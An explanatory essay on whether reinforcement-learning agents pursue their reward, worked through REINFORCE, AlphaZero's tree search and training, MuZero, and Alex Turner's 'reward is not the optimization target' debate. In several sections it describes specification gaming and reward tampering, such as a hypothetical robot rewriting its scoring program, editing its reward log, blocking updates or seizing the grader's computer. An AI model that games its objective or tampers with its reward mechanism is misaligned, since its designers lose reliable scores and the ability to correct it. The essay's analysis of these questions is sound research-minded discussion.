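# Do agents trained by reinforcement optimise their reward? AlphaZero as a test case

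## What reward is and what it means to optimise it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. The system acts, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and a training process changes the system so that actions with good scores become more common. Unlike supervised learning, the method doesn't need examples that people have labelled with the correct answer. Engineers have used it to train robots, language models, and game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to play chess, shogi and Go.

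*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto (second edition, 2018), describes reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Researchers disagree about whether this also describes what the trained system aims to do. The answer matters for safety, because a capable system that aimed to maximise its own reward would have a reason to take over whatever produces that reward.

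### The robot and its score

A hypothetical robot has the job of putting rubbish in a bin. A scoring program connected to a camera above the bin issues a reward of 1 each time an object drops past the rim. At all other times the reward is 0. Sutton and Barto use a similar example, an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and -3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

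The robot's control program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. Sutton and Barto count the robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment. They also count the computation of reward, even when it happens inside the robot, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. This is an assumption of the mathematics, and a real robot with a long enough arm might well reach the camera used to compute its reward.

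At each time step, the control program receives a description of the situation, called the state, and picks an action. At the next step, it receives a new state and a reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. In modern systems, the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters.

A single reward says little about how well the robot is doing, so the theory adds rewards up over time. The sum is the return:

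G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Each R is the reward at one step, and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a can that lands in the bin on the third step adds 0.81 to the return, and one that lands on the sixth adds about 0.59. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts.

The value of a state is the return the robot can expect from there if it keeps following its policy, and a value function assigns a value to every state. An empty hallway earns the robot nothing, but if the hallway leads to a kitchen full of cans, its value is high. Rewards come directly from the environment, whereas the learner has to estimate values from experience and can get them wrong. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, since a program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A program rewarded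 only for wins may still learn to assign a high value to positions where it is a rook ahead, because they tend to come before wins.

### Acting with and without a model

Some systems also have a model of the environment, meaning anything that predicts the state and reward that will follow an action. Model-based methods choose actions by predicting their consequences, while model-free methods rely instead on responses learned by trial and error.

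Sutton and Barto illustrate the contrast with a rat in a maze. The rat turns left or right at a first fork and again at a second, and the four end boxes hold rewards of 0, 4, 2 and 3. With enough practice, a rat using either method learns to go left and then right, to the 4. Someone then places the rat directly in that box, where it finds that the reward has shrunk to 1. A model-based rat updates its model, compares the routes again, and on its next run turns right twice to collect the 3. A model-free rat still goes to the old box, and may have to make the trip many times before its habits change.

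Real rats behave in both ways. In a 1981 experiment that Sutton and Barto describe, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of the rats with a drug that causes nausea. When they returned the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, the injected rats pressed it less from the start, even though pressing it had never led to sickness. In 1982, Adams found that this effect was strong in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but almost absent in rats that had made 500. The usual explanation, which not every psychologist accepts, is that the rats with less practice were planning and those with more had formed a habit.

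Artificial systems differ in the same way, which is why planning comes up so often in arguments about what they aim at. A system that changes its behaviour as soon as it learns that a reward has moved is more plausibly pursuing reward than one that carries on as before.

### What reward does during training

The simplest way to train a policy directly is an algorithm called REINFORCE, which Williams published in its best-known form in 1992. The robot runs its current policy for one episode, say ten minutes of tidying, while the training process records every state, action and reward. Then, for each step of the episode, it changes the parameters by this rule:

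change in θ = α (G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

Reading from the right:

- π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a, the one the robot took, in state s.
- ∇ log π(a|s) is a direction: the way to shift the parameters so as to raise that probability most. The logarithm has the effect of dividing by the probability, so that actions the policy already favours do not win merely by coming up more often.
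- G is the return that followed the action.
- b is the baseline, a number to compare G with. A common choice is the estimated value of state s, so that G − b measures how much better things went than expected.
- α is the step size, a small positive number that sets how far each update moves the parameters.
- θ is the full list of the policy's parameters.

For example, suppose the robot is holding a can over the bin and may either release it or toss it on the floor. The policy has a numerical preference for each action, and these start equal, so each action has a probability of one half. Suppose also that α is 0.1 and b is 0.5. If the robot happens to release the can, it earns a reward of 1. The rule then raises the preference for releasing by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025 and lowers the preference for tossing by the same amount, so the probability of releasing rises from 50 to about 51.2 per cent.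 Over thousands of such updates, the robot learns to put cans in the bin.

Reward enters this rule as a multiplier that sets how far the parameters move and whether the change makes the action more or less likely. Because the multiplier is G − b rather than G alone, a robot that usually puts three cans in the bin but this time puts in only one becomes less likely to repeat what it did, even though it earned reward.

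The policy takes in a state and outputs probabilities, and G appears nowhere in it. If an engineer switched off the scoring program after training, the robot would act as before. The stored preferences are not forecasts of reward either. Sutton and Barto point out that such a preference "has no interpretation in terms of reward". Adding 1,000 to all of them would not change the robot's behaviour.

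The update rule shows only that a policy can learn from reward without ever receiving it as an input. Reward may still matter to the policy in other ways. Designers can feed past rewards to a network as an input. Many model-free methods store estimates of return and pick the action with the highest estimate. A large enough network might also develop an internal estimate of its reward because doing so improved its performance.

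On average, the REINFORCE update points in the direction in which expected return rises fastest. With small enough steps, the policy's expected return therefore rises towards a local optimum, where no slight change to the policy would improve it. It is therefore correct to call REINFORCE a method for maximising reward, as a description of the training process.

### Trained on reward, pursuing reward, optimal for reward

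In everyday talk about these systems, people conflate three claims. The first is that training used reward to shape the system. The second is that the system pursues reward, choosing its actions in order to get it. The third is that the system is optimal for reward, so no other policy would get more.

One of these claims can easily be true without another. Suppose the bin is the only green object in the flat where the robot trains, and the robot learns to carry rubbish to large green things. Training on reward produced this policy, and in that flat it may get as much reward as any policy could. In a flat with a green laundry basket, however, the robot will fill the basket with rubbish and get no reward. Its policy was optimal in the first flat even though the robot wasn't pursuing reward there. Conversely, a robot that plans every move to maximise expected reward may still get little of it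 because its map of the building is poor.

If the robot's arm can reach the computer that runs the scoring program, the policy with the highest possible return may be one that seizes the computer. Training won't necessarily find this policy, because REINFORCE converges to a local optimum at best and can strengthen only what the robot has tried. An argument about what the best policy would do must therefore also show that training would find that policy before it applies to the trained robot.

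Part of the confusion comes from the word "agent". Sutton and Barto use it for both the learner and the decision maker, and they write that the agent's "sole objective is to maximize the total reward it receives". It helps to separate the training process from the trained system. The training process computes returns and changes parameters, and its target is expected return, which can be shown algebraically for REINFORCE. The trained system chooses actions once training is over, and its target, if it has one, is whatever it keeps acting to bring about when circumstances change. Identifying that target takes experiments and a clear definition of the trained system. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure, and the two together may have a target that the network alone lacks.

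Sutton and Barto similarly warn that "reinforcement learning" names both a kind of problem and the methods for solving it, and that failing to keep these apart "is the source of many confusions". Their definition, which refers to maximising reward, states the problem. So does their reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. The hypothesis is a proposal about how to write goals down, so someone could accept it in full and still hold that a particular robot, once trained, does not pursue reward. Some in the field doubt even the proposal, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the implicit assumptions that researchers ought to relax.

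### From the action to the parameter update

"Getting reward" can refer to any of several events in the chain of causes that runs from the robot's action to the change in its parameters. The grader is the part of this chain that scores the outcome. It consists of the camera and the scoring program in the robot's case, and might be a set of automatic tests for a language model that writes software.

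| Link | In the robot's case | How the robot might interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The gripper opens | |
| State of the world | A can lies in the bin | It tips the bin out and collects the same cans again |
| What the grader observes | The camera registers an object passing the rim | It dips one can in and out of view |
| Computed reward | The scoring program returns 1 | It rewrites the program to return 1,000 |
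| Stored number | A log file records the 1 | It edits the log file |
| Parameter update | The training process reads the log and changes θ | It blocks the update |

Interference at the second and third links is specification gaming, in which the robot scores well through an unintended solution without changing the reward mechanism. DeepMind (2020) defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and compares it to a student who copies someone else's homework to get the right answers. The company had collected around 60 examples from artificial systems by then. Interference at the fourth and fifth links is reward tampering, in which the system changes the mechanism that computes or stores the reward. Blocking the update is different from both because it need not raise the reward.

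The boundary between gaming the specification and tampering with the mechanism is least clear at the camera. A robot that dips a can in and out of view is gaming the specification. A robot that tapes a photograph of falling cans over the lens has altered the designer's equipment, though the scoring program still runs as written. This is tampering if the camera counts as part of the mechanism, and gaming if it counts as an input. Either classification is defensible if applied consistently.

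Much of the literature uses "reward hacking" for both. Course slides from the University of Illinois, for example, treat it as another name for specification gaming and say that an AI may learn to maximise its reward function in ways its designers did not imagine. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) gives a formal definition that compares the true reward function with an imperfect proxy. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true function, and a proxy is unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return on the true function. The paper argues that intuitive ways of making a proxy unhackable, such as leaving terms out of the reward function, usually fail. That is useful to someone designing a reward, but the definition does not specify what the agent is aiming at, since a robot could do badly on the true function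 while aiming at the proxy, at green objects, or at nothing in particular.

### Turner's definition of a reward optimiser

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner proposed a sharper test in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls a system a reward optimiser if it collects a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. His example is a person eating pizza, which normally triggers reward in the brain. A reward optimiser would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

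A test for the robot might offer it a bin and a button. The bin's camera is switched off, so putting a can there cleans it up but earns no reward. The button adds 1 to the log without cleaning anything up. The robot has already learned how both work. If it keeps choosing the button across many rooms and arrangements, rather than filling the bin, it is a reward optimiser. In ordinary training, putting rubbish in the bin also adds reward to the log, so good performance there cannot show which of the two the robot is pursuing.

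This is a test of behaviour, so one can apply it without first working out how a neural network stores its goals, if it stores them at all. Turner adds that a system can meet the definition without explicitly representing reward or searching for ways to get it. A table of responses would qualify if its entries sent the robot to the button reliably enough, but a robot with a perfect internal model of its reward would not qualify if it used that model to stay away from the button.

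An agent's behaviour is not enough to establish its motive. A robot may press the button because pressing it puts a number in the log, or because it has come to value pressing buttons for its own sake. In a December 2025 post on his website, TurnTrout, Turner concedes that different motivations can produce identical behaviour and that nobody knows how to test reliably why an AI took an action.

Specification gaming is also hard to classify under this definition. A robot that dips one can in and out of view looks like a reward optimiser because it gets reward without doing the task. Most cases of gaming are not a clean test, though, because doing the task would also have earned reward and was only harder. The post on TurnTrout addresses this by listing what would prove its author wrong. The system must choose reward over the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks; the behaviour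 must come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that teach it to maximise reward; and the system must try to influence the reward signal itself. The last condition makes this test narrower than the 2022 one, which a robot could meet without touching the scoring program or the log.

### How the dispute began

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, published in July 2022, Turner quoted Sutton and Barto's sentence about maximising a numerical reward signal and denied that trained systems will, in general, make reward their goal. He argued that reward instead shapes a system's habits of thought and action. In September 2023 he added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. AlphaZero falls outside this group because it plans ahead with a model of the game. In March 2024, in the discussion under a later essay by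 Turner, Gwern Branwen cited AlphaZero as a system that clearly does optimise its reward. Turner replied that even AlphaZero does not.

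## How AlphaZero chooses a move and how it learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates a position in a single pass, with a search procedure that uses the network to look ahead. Training changes the network but leaves the search procedure as its programmers wrote it. The trained system includes both parts, because AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching, both in training and in matches.

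The preprint *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), published in *Science*, gave a fuller account and changed some of the figures. In both versions, AlphaZero starts with random parameters and learns entirely from games against itself. It is given the exact rules, but no human games or handwritten advice about good play. The algorithm is the same for chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

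### The network's two outputs

The network is a function of the position s, with parameters θ:

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

In chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8. Most mark where each kind of piece stands in the current position and the seven before it. The rest encode facts that the rules depend on, such as castling rights and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. No grid contains a reward or the result of an earlier game.

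The first output, p, is a list of probabilities, one for each of 4,672 ways of moving a piece. The program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the others. This output is a policy in the sense of the previous section, and the program could play from it without search.

The second output, v, is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game from position s, where a loss counts as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as 1. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) treats the result of a board game as a reward that arrives at the last step. With no other rewards and no discounting, the return from any position is the result of the game, so v is an ordinary value function.

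Because v is an expected result, different kinds of positions can have the same v. A position certain to be drawn has an expected result of 0, and so does one in which each side wins half the time. The open-source chess program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) follows the same design but distinguishes these cases. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* explains that its network outputs a win, draw and loss score, while AlphaZero's outputs a single number.

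### One simulation

AlphaZero chooses a move by Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, called the root, it runs several hundred simulations to build a tree of positions that could follow. Each simulation traces one line of play through the tree and adds at most one new position to it. AlphaZero uses the rules of the game to work out what position each move leads to.

For every move a from a position s in the tree, the search keeps four numbers:

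- P(s,a) is the probability that the network gave to the move.
- N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have gone through the move.
- W(s,a) is the sum of the results that those simulations passed back.
- Q(s,a) is their average, W(s,a) divided by N(s,a), or 0 if the search has not yet tried the move.

A simulation then has four steps.

1. **Select.** From the root, the search follows the move with the highest score, then does the same at the next position, until it arrives at a position that it has not yet evaluated or at a finished game. The score is

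   Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

   where N(s) is the number of times the search has already chosen a move from s.
2. **Expand.** If the position is new and the game is still going, the search adds it to the tree, with N and W at 0 for each legal move from it.
3. **Evaluate.** The network supplies p and v for the new position. The search stores p as the P values of the new moves and uses v as the result of the simulation. If the position is a finished game, the search takes the result from the rules instead.
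4. **Back up.** The search returns along the line it followed, adding 1 to N and the result to W at each move.

The first term of the score, Q, favours moves that have led to good results so far. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has seldom tried. This second term shrinks as the search visits a move more often and grows slowly while the search tries other moves, so the search eventually returns to moves it has neglected.

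The value of c sets the balance between the two terms. *UCB, Monte Carlo Tree Search, AlphaZero* (Straka, 2024) gives it as 1.25 plus a small amount that rises with N(s), reaching about 1.29 after 800 simulations. Straka adds that DeepMind published no experiments to support these settings.

Chess has two players with opposite interests, so the search also flips the sign of the result at each level of the tree. A simulation that ends in a win for Black adds 1 to W for Black's moves along the line and subtracts 1 for White's. The search therefore picks the best moves for whichever player is to move.

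In the evaluation step, the network usually acts as a leaf evaluator, estimating the result of the game from the position where the search stops. If the game has ended there, Schrittwieser and colleagues confirm that AlphaZero uses the true result from the simulator instead of the network's estimate. Silver and colleagues list scoring finished games among the ways the search uses the rules.

### A search worked by hand

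Suppose White has two candidate moves. Move A takes Black's queen with the rook that was guarding White's back rank, which lets Black reply with checkmate. Move B pushes a pawn to give White's king an escape square. The network gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4. Among Black's replies to A, it gives the checkmate the highest probability. The constant c is 1.25, and all results are from White's point of view.

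| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Move tried | Result passed back | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | A | +0.8 | Network's estimate |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.50 | A | −1 | Rules (checkmate) |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.71 | B | +0.1 | Network's estimate |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.53 | B | +0.2 | Network's estimate |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.48 | B | +0.3 | Network's estimate |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.48 | B | +0.2 | Network's estimate |

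At the start N(s) is 0, so both moves score 0. In this example, a tie goes to the move with the higher probability, so the search tries A and reaches a position in which White is a queen ahead. The network has learned that such positions usually lead to wins, so it returns +0.8. This estimate is wrong because it does not account for the mate.

Before the second simulation, the score of A is 0.8 + 1.25 × 0.6 × √1 / 2, or 1.175, and the score of B is 0 + 1.25 × 0.4 × √1 / 1, or 0.5. The search goes through A again. The position after A is already in the tree, so the search continues to a reply by Black, which is checkmate. Checkmate counts as −1 under the rules, and the search uses this value instead of the network's estimate. A's average falls from 0.8 to −0.1.

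B now has the higher score, so the next four simulations go through B. Each reaches a position that the network has not evaluated before and where the game is not over, so the network estimates its value. The four estimates average 0.2, but all of them could be wrong in the way that the first estimate for A was.

After six simulations, A has two visits and an average of −0.1, while B has four visits and an average of 0.2. A seventh simulation would return to A, because A's score has risen to 0.51, above B's 0.44. Black's mating reply has the best possible average for Black, so the search would follow it again, and A's average would drop to −0.4.

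The faulty estimate of +0.8 stays in A's average, but its weight shrinks as more results come in. Traditional chess programs instead assume the best reply at every turn, so they would have valued A at −1 as soon as they found the mate. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over a large subtree tends to cancel out the large errors a neural network can occasionally make, whereas the traditional method carries the largest error up to the root. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this kind of tree search converges on the result of perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit. AlphaZero stops long before that point, so the quality of its moves depends heavily on the quality of v.

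### From visit counts to a move

After the simulations, the program converts the number of times the search visited each move from the root into probabilities. In the example, these are 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. These probabilities are the search policy, written π. In a match, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, which here is B.

Visit counts are more reliable than averages because a single estimate that is too high can give a move a high average. After the first simulation, move A's average of 0.8 was based on only one estimate. A move gets many visits only if its average stays high as the search looks further ahead.

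AlphaZero needs some variety in its training games. According to Straka, it picks each of the first 30 moves of a game at random, in proportion to the visit counts, and plays the most visited move after that. It also mixes random noise into the P values at the root, with a weight of one quarter, so that the search sometimes explores moves to which the network assigns almost no probability.

Silver and colleagues print part of a search from a game against Stockfish, then the strongest traditional chess program. They show the tree after 100 simulations and at each tenfold increase up to a million. White could advance one pawn to c6 or another to d5. The search explored c6, but AlphaZero eventually played d5. The parameters stayed the same throughout, so any change in the favoured move came from the growing tree.

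### Learning from self-play

To produce training data, AlphaZero plays both sides of a game and runs a new search before every move. When the game ends, the rules determine its result z, which is −1, 0 or 1. Chess and shogi games that exceed a maximum length count as draws. The training data for each position consists of the position s, the search policy π, and the result z from the point of view of the player to move.

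The training process adjusts the parameters to make the following number, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term of the loss is the squared difference between the network's estimate and the result of the game. The second multiplies each move's share of the search visits, π, by the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, p, then adds up the products and reverses the sign. For a given π, this term is lowest when p matches π. The third term penalises large parameters to limit overfitting to chance patterns in the data. Its constant c is different from the one used in the search.

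In the example, suppose that the network's estimate for the root was 0.3 and that White went on to win. This position contributes (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49, to the first term, and the update pushes v upwards. It contributes about 0.78 to the second term, which would fall to about 0.64 if p matched the search's 1/3 and 2/3 exactly, so the update lowers the probability of A and raises the probability of B.

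If White had lost the game, the first term would have been 1.69 and the update would have pushed v down. The second term would have been the same, so the network would still have become more likely to play B. Under REINFORCE, a bad enough return would have made that move less likely. AlphaZero trains v to predict the result of the game, and the result affects the policy only through later searches that use v.

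The policy also learns from results that occur only inside the search. The checkmate in the example was one of these, and the real game may never have come near it. It still reduced A's share of the visits, which made π favour B, and training then moved p towards π.

Straka calls the search a policy improvement operator. The network outputs p, the search turns it into a stronger policy π, and the network learns to output a policy closer to π without searching. The next search starts from a better p and v. Early in training, both outputs are close to noise, and only the results of finished games are reliable. Positions near the end of a game are the easiest to learn because few moves separate them from the result. Once v is reliable for those positions, searches that stop there return useful estimates, and play improves at earlier stages of the game.

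AlphaGo Zero, the Go program AlphaZero builds on, compared each new network with the best earlier one and used the new one for self-play only if it won by a margin of 55 per cent. AlphaZero drops this check and always plays with its latest parameters. According to Straka, it trains on positions from the million most recent games.

The preprint gives these figures for the three training runs:

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
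|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations per move | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Time per move in self-play | 40 ms | 80 ms | 200 ms |
| Games of self-play | 44 million | 24 million | 21 million |
| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |

Each run consisted of 700,000 updates, each using 4,096 positions. Training times were short because 5,000 of Google's specialised processors, called TPUs, generated the games in parallel. The *Science* paper gives the same times as the preprint for chess and shogi, but 13 days for Go. It also reports 16 newer TPUs for updating the network, while the preprint reports 64.

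### Predicting well and scoring well

AlphaZero's training optimises reward less directly than REINFORCE does. The loss measures how well the network predicts game results and how closely it imitates the search, but no term measures how many games the program wins. Playing strength rises because better predictions usually lead to better searches.

In *AlphaZeroES*, Martin and Sandholm (2025) tested whether the difference matters. They trained a later variant of AlphaZero in two ways, with the same network architecture and search. One version used the standard kind of loss. The other used evolution strategies, a method that aims to maximise the score itself by trying small random changes to the parameters and shifting them towards the changes that score best. The single-agent tasks included pushing boxes into storage places and finding the shortest tour through a set of cities.

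The version optimised for the score did much better in all five tasks. Martin and Sandholm suggest that the standard loss rewards self-consistency, meaning agreement between the network and the search, and that a system may not need much of it to perform well. Their networks were tiny, with hidden layers of 16 units, and each search had only eight simulations, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether the same change would improve AlphaZero at chess. It does show that training can lower this kind of loss without finding the parameters that earn the highest score.

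### How AlphaGo and MuZero differ

Each simulation in AlphaZero runs only from the root to a leaf, where the estimate v replaces the random games used in older forms of Monte Carlo tree search. In the classical version that Straka sets out, the search adds a new position to the tree, plays random moves from there until the game is over, and passes the outcome back. These random games are the reason for "Monte Carlo" in the name, which is still used for AlphaZero's search. Accounts of AlphaZero often say incorrectly that it plays them too. The preprint may add to the confusion by describing a search as a series of "simulated games of self-play".

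AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, stood between the two. When its search reached a new position, it combined a value network's estimate with the outcome of a quick game, played to the end by sampling moves from a small, fast policy. Every such evaluation therefore included the true result of a finished game, even early in the match, although the play that produced it was often poor. AlphaGo also learned differently. Its designers first trained a network to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server, and then improved it by policy-gradient training against earlier versions of itself.

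MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced in 2019, removes true results from the search. AlphaZero needs the rules to look ahead, but many tasks have no exact set of rules, so MuZero learns its own model. One part of its network turns the observed position, or the recent frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state. A second part takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third part gives p and v for any hidden state, much as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

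The search adds up the rewards that the model predicts along a line of play and then adds the estimate for the point where it stops:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv

Each r is a predicted reward, γ is the discount rate and n is the number of steps. In the Atari video games that DeepMind tested MuZero on, the rewards are points that the player can earn at any moment, so the predicted rewards can make up much of the sum. Board games have no rewards before the end, so in those games the search relies almost entirely on v.

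MuZero's training compares these predictions with what happened in real play. Its loss has the same parts as AlphaZero's, plus a term for the gap between predicted and observed rewards. The hidden states need only support good predictions of policy, value and reward, and don't have to resemble a real board.

MuZero's search would treat the checkmate in the example differently. It receives no signal that the game has ended, so it uses the network's value there as it would anywhere else, and it can even continue past the checkmate. Training teaches the network to keep predicting the same result beyond the end of a game, but if the network has learned this badly for some position, no rule corrects it. MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero's strength in all three board games. At Go, its learned model also worked well in searches of up to 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with searches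 of about a tenth of a second.

| | AlphaGo | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of future positions | Rules | Rules | Learned model |
| Result at an unfinished leaf | Network's estimate combined with a quick game played to the end | Network's estimate | Network's estimate, plus predicted rewards on the way |
| Result at a finished game | Rules | Rules | Network's estimate |

### What remains when AlphaZero plays a match

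DeepMind ran AlphaZero on a single machine with four TPUs for its matches, and used the thousands of processors that generated self-play games only during training. During a match, the parameters stay fixed and no process computes a loss. The match has a result, but no part of the program receives it as a reward or learns from it. A match therefore has no reward signal, if that term means the number that the training process computes and uses to change the system.

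The search still works as it did in training. It gets estimates from the network, and when a line of play reaches the end of a game, it scores that game by the rules. These scores use the same scale as z, from −1 to 1, and affect which move the program plays next.

Suppose an engineer altered the trained program so that its search scored every checkmate against White as a win for White. In the example, the second simulation would return +1 and raise A's average to 0.9. The program would take the queen, and Black would checkmate it. If the engineer instead altered only the code that computes z for training, the match would go exactly as before. Turner and his critics disagree about, among other things, whether a score inside the search counts as reward.

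How much these scores matter depends on the stage of the game. In the opening, 800 simulations seldom reach a finished game, so nearly every number in the tree is an estimate. Near a forced mate, the scores of finished games can determine which move AlphaZero chooses. An estimate can also end a game. In the 2017 matches, AlphaZero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5 per cent.

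## The case that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

Turner built his case around a simpler kind of system than AlphaZero: a policy network that learns by a method such as REINFORCE and acts without searching ahead. He announced two claims in *Reward is not the optimization target*, and in December 2025 he wrote that another had run through the essay as well. Together they are:

- Reward is not, by definition, what a trained system aims at.
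- In realistic settings, a reward function is not a statement of goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not primarily pursue the reward signal.

Logic can settle whether reward is, by definition, an agent's target. Whether a reward function represents a goal depends partly on how people use words. What trained systems pursue is an empirical question, and some of Turner's arguments about it are much stronger than others.

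### Whether the definition settles it

Turner remembers prominent writers in 2022 predicting disaster from AI on the assumption that reinforcement learning inherently produces reward maximisers. He had once shared the assumption, even while writing a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning theory. Some readers defended it on the Alignment Forum, where Turner posts as TurnTrout. One argued that these agents must optimise reward, because a system that didn't would not be a reinforcement learning agent. Another pointed out that gradient ascent moves a network towards parameters that earn high reward, so the model does optimise reward in that sense.

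Both comments describe the training process correctly, but neither establishes what the trained system will do. The robot trained with reward learned to carry rubbish to large green things, so in a flat with a green laundry basket it puts rubbish in the basket. Defining "agent" to exclude the robot would not change this behaviour.

Turner had a similar disagreement with the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio after Bengio gave a talk at an alignment workshop. A reader of Turner's account suggested that Bengio had meant the training process, while Turner meant the trained policy. Turner replied that Bengio had been talking about how trained policies would behave in situations unlike their training.

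Critics mostly accept that reward is not an agent's goal by definition. Several complained that the field already knew this from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on trained systems that acquire objectives of their own. The point is also weaker than readers sometimes think. Olli Järviniemi, who ranked the essay among the top posts of its year, retracted his review and later reinstated it with a clarification. He still agreed with the point about the definition, but he considered reward-seeking behaviour very likely.

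### Whether a reward function states a goal

A utility function gives every outcome, including those that never happen, a number for how good it is. A reward function also returns numbers, but policy-gradient training uses them only to set the size and direction of parameter updates.

Suppose a designer writes two scoring programs for the robot. Both return 1 for a can in the bin, but for a can thrown out of the window, one returns −1,000 and the other returns +1,000. As statements of what the designer wants, the programs are close to opposites. But if the robot never throws a can out of the window during training, then training with either program produces the same parameters, given the same random choices.

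To speed up learning, designers may also give the robot a reward of 0.1 for picking up a can, without believing that a can in the gripper is worth a tenth of a can in the bin. Turner considers this practice, called reward shaping, the most prominent counterexample to the view that rewards express what the designer ultimately wants. He concludes that researchers should ask what habits of thought a given series of rewards will build, and stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximise.

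Some of the disagreement is about wording. One critic asked what would change if people went on calling reward an objective while accepting that it affects behaviour only through parameter updates. Turner answered that the word misleads people, which concerns how readers understand it more than how the machines work. Another critic objected that improving the reward function is one of the few good ways to influence what a system learns. Turner replied that he had little idea how to improve one, because he didn't know which rewards produce which thoughts and so couldn't tell whether a change had helped. In the Forum copy of his essay, he concludes that reward is not an optimisation target at all. In the copy on his website, he makes only the milder claim that reward does not automatically describe the trained system's values, which is easier to defend.

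*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a different reason not to read a reward function as a statement of goals. It argues that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, an AI assistant can't tell from the choice whether she prefers the taste or is looking after her health.

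Their mathematical example has three states. The agent starts in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave has a small chance of success, and a successful attempt takes the agent to a stepping stone with a reward of −1. From there it can move on to a goal with a large reward and then return to the ordinary state, or stay on the stepping stone indefinitely.

If the goal gives a reward of 20 and one attempt in 100 succeeds, a full round takes 102 steps on average and yields 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designer knows that the stepping stone leads somewhere good and so scores it +1 instead of −1. By the designer's scores, a full round yields 21, or about 0.21 per step, while standing on the stepping stone yields 1 per step. An agent that maximises these scores will stand there forever. By the true scores, it averages −1 per step, the worst average possible.

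Marklund and colleagues prove that in this example even a slight mixture of means and ends causes the failure, if the reward for the goal is large enough and the goal is hard enough to reach again. They also show how the mixture can arise when a program learns a reward function from people's choices. People choose partly by what they expect to happen later, but a common learning method assumes that each choice reflects only immediate reward. The proof of severe failure covers only the three-state example and assumes an agent that maximises its score. It therefore supports Turner's view of reward functions but not his prediction about trained systems.

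### What reinforcement strengthens

Turner bases that prediction mainly on how learning works. He imagines a person who goes for pizza with friends after work. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning then strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as the thought that it would be fun to see friends, the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, and the decision to raise a slice to their mouth when they are hungry and it is in front of them. If the person was also thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning strengthens that thought too, and they become a little more likely to act for the sake of reward next time.

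Turner suggests calling reward a "cognition-updater" to avoid the word's pleasant associations. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot bins some rubbish, and each press makes the robot's network more likely to do the same in similar situations. Turner expects the network's activity at those moments to be mostly about rubbish: where it is, how to grip it and where to take it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it will know that pressing the button would make it more likely to press the button again, but its training so far has given it no reason to want that.

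The first version of this argument was too strong, because a REINFORCE update can create new computations as well as strengthen existing ones. Turner acknowledged in November 2022 that reward does not, in general, merely reinforce earlier computations. He revised his essay to describe reward as making certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

He also replaced a sentence that much of the argument had depended on. TurnTrout records that the essay originally said agents which don't think about reward before getting it will not become reward optimisers. The new text says only that the most direct way to become one is to already be making decisions for the sake of reward. This allows for a reward optimiser that starts with no thoughts of reward, but suggests that it is less likely.

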